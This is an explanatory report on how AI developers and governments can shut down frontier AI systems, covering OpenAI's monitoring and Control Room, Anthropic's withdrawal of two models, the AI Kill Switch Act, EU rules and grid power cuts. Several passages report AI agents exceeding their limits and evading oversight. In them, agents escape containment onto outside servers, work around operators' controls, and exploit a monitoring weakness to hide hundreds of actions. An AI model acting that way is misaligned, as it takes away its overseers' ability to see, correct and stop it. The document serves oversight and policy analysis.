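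OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run a model. At that rate, a company that monitors more than $4 million worth of computing a year spends more on monitoring than on salaries for a round-the-clock engineering rota, estimated earlier at $0.8 million a year. Detection is therefore likely to be the largest part of a frontier developer's standing cost.

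The June 27 alert illustrates the lack of clear thresholds for an emergency response, a problem that Somani and colleagues at RAND had found in 2025. After the incident, OpenAI began drawing up severity levels that would determine which behavior staff must escalate, who must respond, and who may pause a system or approve its return. These levels cover most of RAND's advice on escalation. RAND's advice to hold regular exercises matters just as much, because people who have never paused an important experiment may hesitate the first time.

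### A fast alert and a failed switch

On September 20, an OpenAI research model in training used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI said it contained the incident, and it paused training of its most capable models.

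OpenAI's weak point in July was deciding on a shutdown, but in September the switch itself failed. The September incident would have looked like a success if OpenAI had judged its readiness only by how quickly it noticed and responded. One failure is too little evidence to estimate a probability of failure on demand, but it shows that a company with strong technical staff could still have a switch that didn't work two months after a serious incident.

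This was the second pause at OpenAI in three months, and the two differed in how much they covered and how they ended.

| Pause | What stopped | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| After the July incident | Research runs of frontier models that could execute code or use tools with internet access | OpenAI reviewed each kind of work separately before allowing it to resume |
| Announced on August 18 | Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release, for two weeks | Work returned under stricter controls, and the largest run restarted on August 28 |
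| After September 20 | Training and internal use of the most capable models | Both resumed on October 1, after 11 days |

*The first two rows belong to the same response to the July incident.*

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the August 28 date and reports that some smaller experiments stayed on hold. The staged return resembles the restart conditions discussed earlier and was much more cautious than the two-day turnaround at the start of July.

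Before the October restart, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents succeeded in several ways and found previously unknown software flaws, which the company then fixed. OpenAI said in a statement quoted by Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* that it had found no easy route to the internet that would also hide the agents' activity from its monitors. The company had also improved its shutdown systems.

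Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, found several weaknesses in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but that the reviewers had not verified the fixes. Hidden actions are a serious problem for the 30-minute rule because the half hour starts only when an alert arrives.

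OpenAI has also told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. Most of those incidents may have been minor, but with so many, an operator should probably expect to use its mildest shutdown measures often. Even a company that believes severe emergencies are very rare therefore has reason to keep those measures on hot standby.

### Permission that lasts 35 seconds

In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central shutdown system for its research. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* explains how it works. Every training run, test or data-processing job has its own identifier. Before a model produces an answer, the software running it requests permission from Control Room, which denies it if someone has stopped the job. The model's output ends within 35 seconds of the decision to stop. The delay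 occurs because the software stores each permission for a short time, and OpenAI wants to reduce it to zero.

Control Room keeps models off by default, as Petrie proposed for chips, but its permissions last seconds, while his licences would last days. If the service breaks down or an attacker disables it, every request to a model fails until it recovers. Unlike the failure of an ordinary off switch, a breakdown would be hard to miss, because the researchers' models would stop working. The remaining dangers are that Control Room grants permission it should have refused, or that a model runs without requesting permission. OpenAI continually checks for models running outside the system, and such checks might have found the version that stayed on until July 29.

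The fail-closed setting initially applied to frontier research, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days. The setting causes more false activations, since a fault in one service or an intruder can now halt a whole research program. This risk is acceptable in research, where a short interruption costs money but rarely hurts anyone, but it would be much harder to justify for a model that hospitals use.

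A second model also monitors each frontier model during training and can trigger Control Room to stop it without waiting for a person. When people make the decision, they have 30 minutes, about 50 times as long as the stop itself takes. Making the stop instant would therefore save little time unless the decision were also automated.

For the public version of Astra, OpenAI uses a milder automatic stop. Monitors check the model's reasoning and actions and interrupt a task that seems unauthorized. In ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, the user may have to review the action before the task continues. For customers who connect their own software to the model, the task ends. OpenAI warns that this will sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Asking the user is a sensible way to resolve a false alarm, but users who want their task finished have a reason to approve the action without reviewing it closely.

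### A withdrawal in one evening

Anthropic's shutdown in June was much faster than OpenAI's in July. Anthropic received the government's order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, according to the statement the programmer Willison (2026) quoted on his blog. Anthropic announced the same day that it had disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers, so the shutdown took less than seven hours. If the 90-minute deadline that Perez cites is right, Fable 5 had to be offline by 6:51 p.m.

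The speed is less surprising given how few steps Anthropic had to complete. The government had already detected what it considered a danger and decided what to do about it. Anthropic had to read the order, choose a way to comply and switch off two products on its own service. It did not have to search for hidden copies or overcome resistance from the models. The activation time was longer than one evening if measured from the first sign of the problem, which the government saw before Anthropic received the order.

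The letter also gave no specific details of the national security concern. A company can't propose a narrower way to remove a danger if it doesn't know what the danger is. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) stresses that Anthropic's general shutdown went further than the order required.

Barring Anthropic's foreign employees could have slowed the repair if they included engineers who knew the models well. An emergency order that bars users should normally exempt the people who have to fix the problem, under supervision if necessary.

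Anthropic's other models stayed available as a fallback. Customers whose software could switch models might have lost little more than some quality. Customers who had built their work around Mythos 5 had a bigger problem, because a weaker model may not find the security flaws they relied on Mythos 5 to find. A fallback that customers would accept for an evening may also be inadequate for the nineteen days Anthropic took to restore Fable 5.

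Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) suggests that companies building on these models may need ways to establish their users' nationality. Such records would be intrusive and would prepare a company only for a repeat of one particular order. A tested way to move customers to another model would help in nearly any shutdown.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has yet faced the hardest case, which is shutting down a widely used system that is also evading its operators. Anthropic withdrew models that many people used, but the models did nothing to prevent the withdrawal. OpenAI had to contain agents that were working around its controls, but no customers depended on them.

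### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act, or H.R. 9917, is the most detailed attempt to make such a capacity compulsory in the United States. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) summarizes it as a duty to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down the most powerful systems. The text is somewhat narrower. Under the July 13 draft of the House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a company would have to be able to do four things:

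- stop a model from producing output
- end users' access to it
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk
- shut the system down.

The bill mentions throttling only in a separate list of measures that the secretary of homeland security must consider requiring. That list describes a graduated response, from slowing a model or disabling one of its abilities to shutting it down completely. It also includes moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version of the model. The secretary could therefore require a fallback, but the bill itself would not guarantee one.

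The duties would apply to systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The secretary would have 90 days after the bill became law to issue the rules and could adjust the definitions every year.

Before issuing an emergency order, the secretary would have to consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence and determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind of covered incident is unintended behavior that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in economic damage. The other kinds, which require no damage, include an AI system interfering with a lawful shutdown, hiding its abilities or actions from a monitor, or pursuing a goal that its developer did not intend. The government could so act on a loss of control before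 anyone was hurt, though it could not use this power in a case like that of June 2026, when someone had shown a way around a model's safeguards but had not yet done any harm with it.

The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied, all "as soon as practicable". Officials would then verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or other evidence. This outside check is one of the bill's best features, because in July OpenAI's staff reported a shutdown as complete six days before it was. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours or go to court within 60 days, but a request for reconsideration would not suspend the order.

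The draft sets no maximum time for a shutdown. A company could take three days if that was as fast as practicable, and it might be able to argue that it was even if it had never hired anyone for night duty. The draft also doesn't require drills, a minimum number of trained staff or monitoring that would detect an emergency, and it has no conditions for lifting an order. The secretary would have to publish standards for shutdowns within 180 days, but they would be voluntary.

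Fines for violating the section on emergency orders could reach $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for most other violations. Defying an order for two days could therefore cost more than a year of hot standby in the earlier cost model. However, a technical defect would not count as a violation if the company corrected it within 30 days of discovering it. This is fair to a company that tests its switch and finds a fault, but a company that never tests will rarely discover a defect, so the 30 days may never begin. Requiring a full test every three months, and counting a missed test as a violation, would remove this advantage of not testing.

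The reporting deadline is too long to support an emergency order. A company would have 15 days to report a covered incident after becoming aware of it. If OpenAI had waited that long after July 20, its report would have arrived on August 4, almost a week after the company shut down the last copy. The secretary would need another source of information or would have to rely on companies to report sooner than the law required. The draft gives companies some incentive to do so, because voluntary disclosure would count in their favor when the secretary set a fine, and the information they submitted would be exempt from public records requests.

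### Whether the Act would have covered the Hugging Face incident

The draft counts an event as a covered incident only if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The July incident began in a test that used an unreleased OpenAI model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) cites both facts as reasons the bill may not apply to the breach that preceded it by days.

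A lawyer for the government could answer that the test ended when the agents left the sandbox, because the draft defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. But OpenAI could make a strong case that the exclusion applied. It also covers "other structured testing", which the draft does not define, and the agents were still working on their assigned test problems when they attacked.

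The draft could cover the main model even though it was not public. OpenAI sold GPT-5.6 Sol, which would probably make it a covered company, and the draft's definition of a covered system depends on development cost, not on whether the system is on sale. But a company with no product on the market would not be covered at all, even if its internal models were more dangerous than anything its competitors sold.

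The exclusion has a good purpose. Developers have to provoke dangerous behavior to study it, and they might test less if every bad result in the laboratory counted as an incident. Lawmakers could keep that protection and still cover a case like the one in July by excluding tests only while their effects stay inside the test environment.

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January, after which its supporters would have to reintroduce it. Their chances may improve then, since Democrats will control Congress and Lieu will join the party's House leadership. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), mandatory kill switches have support in both parties, but the timing of any law is uncertain under a divided government. President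 Trump has resisted measures that might slow the industry. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that the accord he signed with six technology executives in September is voluntary and relies largely on internal and external auditors.

### California and Europe

California's order of September 18, 2026, provides for independent verification. Under H.R. 9917, officials would verify a shutdown only after ordering one. An outside check before an emergency is more useful, provided the verifier sees more than documents. A verifier who watched a full drill could record how long it took to confirm that the system had stopped, and find out whether the staff on duty knew what to do. Federal law might limit what states can require, however. The FRONTIER Act, another bill in Congress, would as first written stop states from imposing new duties on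 AI developers in areas such as outside audits, though one of its sponsors has since proposed letting stricter state laws stand.

British lawmakers rejected an amendment on emergency shutdown, but the European Union's AI Act requires providers to build a way to stop high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure. The person overseeing such a system must be able to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. The organization using the system must assign oversight to someone with the necessary training and authority. The American bill does not address authority within the organization.

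The rule applies to particular uses, though, so it would not by itself have required OpenAI to install a stop button for a research model. The European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The AI Act does not specify how many minutes either kind of stop may take, and it does not require shutdown drills. It mentions backup plans as one way to make a high-risk system robust but does not require them.

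### Why officials can't count on cutting the power

If a developer can't or won't stop its system, the last resort is to cut off the system's electricity. Colgan and colleagues considered a moderately dangerous system that ran on identifiable hardware and that its developer could no longer stop. They concluded that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the power quickly enough. Officials might ignore the legal obstacles in a catastrophe, so the finding applies mainly to the less extreme emergencies that are more likely to come first.

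Officials would first have to find the building that houses the system, which may be difficult when an agent runs on rented machines. If the companies involved refused to act, officials would realistically have to force them through the courts. Colgan and colleagues consider cutting power from the grid a weak backstop at best. Both the legal powers and the institution that would use them are uncertain.

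Even a lawful and prompt order to disconnect a data center from the grid might not stop its machines. In two recent events, data centers lost their grid connection and kept running on their own backup power. If a site had enough fuel for 48 hours, disconnecting it would stop the AI system only after two days, and only if someone also prevented fuel deliveries. In the meantime, the cut could affect neighbors who had no backup. Sending a technician into the building to disconnect the machines would be faster and do less damage, so the authority to enter the site may be more useful than authority over the grid.

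Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision. This criticism only partly applies to H.R. 9917, which would require large developers to have working technical means to stop their systems. The bill would do little about the data centers, network companies and utilities that would have to act if the developer failed. It also might not cover the mid-sized firm in their white paper's scenario, because that firm would probably earn less than $500 million from its adapted model.

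A government could improve its readiness without a new law by rehearsing a court-ordered shutdown with a few willing data center operators. They would need to agree on who receives the order, how to confirm it is genuine, which machines to disconnect and who checks the backup generators. The exercise would move the government from a theoretical legal power to at least a cold standby, and it would cost little compared with building shutdown switches into chips.

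### The arrangements compared

OpenAI's research controls have improved the most. An earlier stop took days, but one should now take about an hour at most after the monitors detect a problem. Laws and government powers remain much less ready, mainly because they don't specify how quickly a system must be stopped, whether shutdowns must be practiced, or what to do if the first method fails.

| Arrangement | Activation time | Testing | Authority | Fallback | Readiness level |
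|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research, July 2026 | Ten days from the July 19 alert to the last copy | Real incident exposed gaps in monitoring | On-call staff, without a clear threshold | None needed, as research could wait | Cold |
| OpenAI's research, since November 2026 | Up to an hour to alert and decide, then 35 seconds | Replay of the July incident and attacks by test agents, after a failed switch in September | Paged staff, or a monitoring model acting alone | None needed, as research can wait | Hot, if staff respond and monitors see the activity |
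| Astra in public use | Automatic | OpenAI's own tests | Monitoring software, with review by the user in some products | The task pauses or ends | Hot, for single tasks |
| Anthropic's withdrawal of two models | Less than seven hours after the order | One real use | US government, through an order to the company | Anthropic's other models | Hot for all users at once, latent for foreign nationals only |
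| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | No limit | No drills required | Secretary of homeland security, after consultation | Optional | Latent |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No limit in minutes | No shutdown drills required | Person assigned by the organization using the system | Optional | Depends on the organization |
| US power to cut electricity | Too slow for an emergency, and longer with backup power | Legal powers uncertain | Unclear, probably through a court | No arrangement specific to AI | Latent |

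*The readiness levels are this reference's own judgment as of December 2026.*
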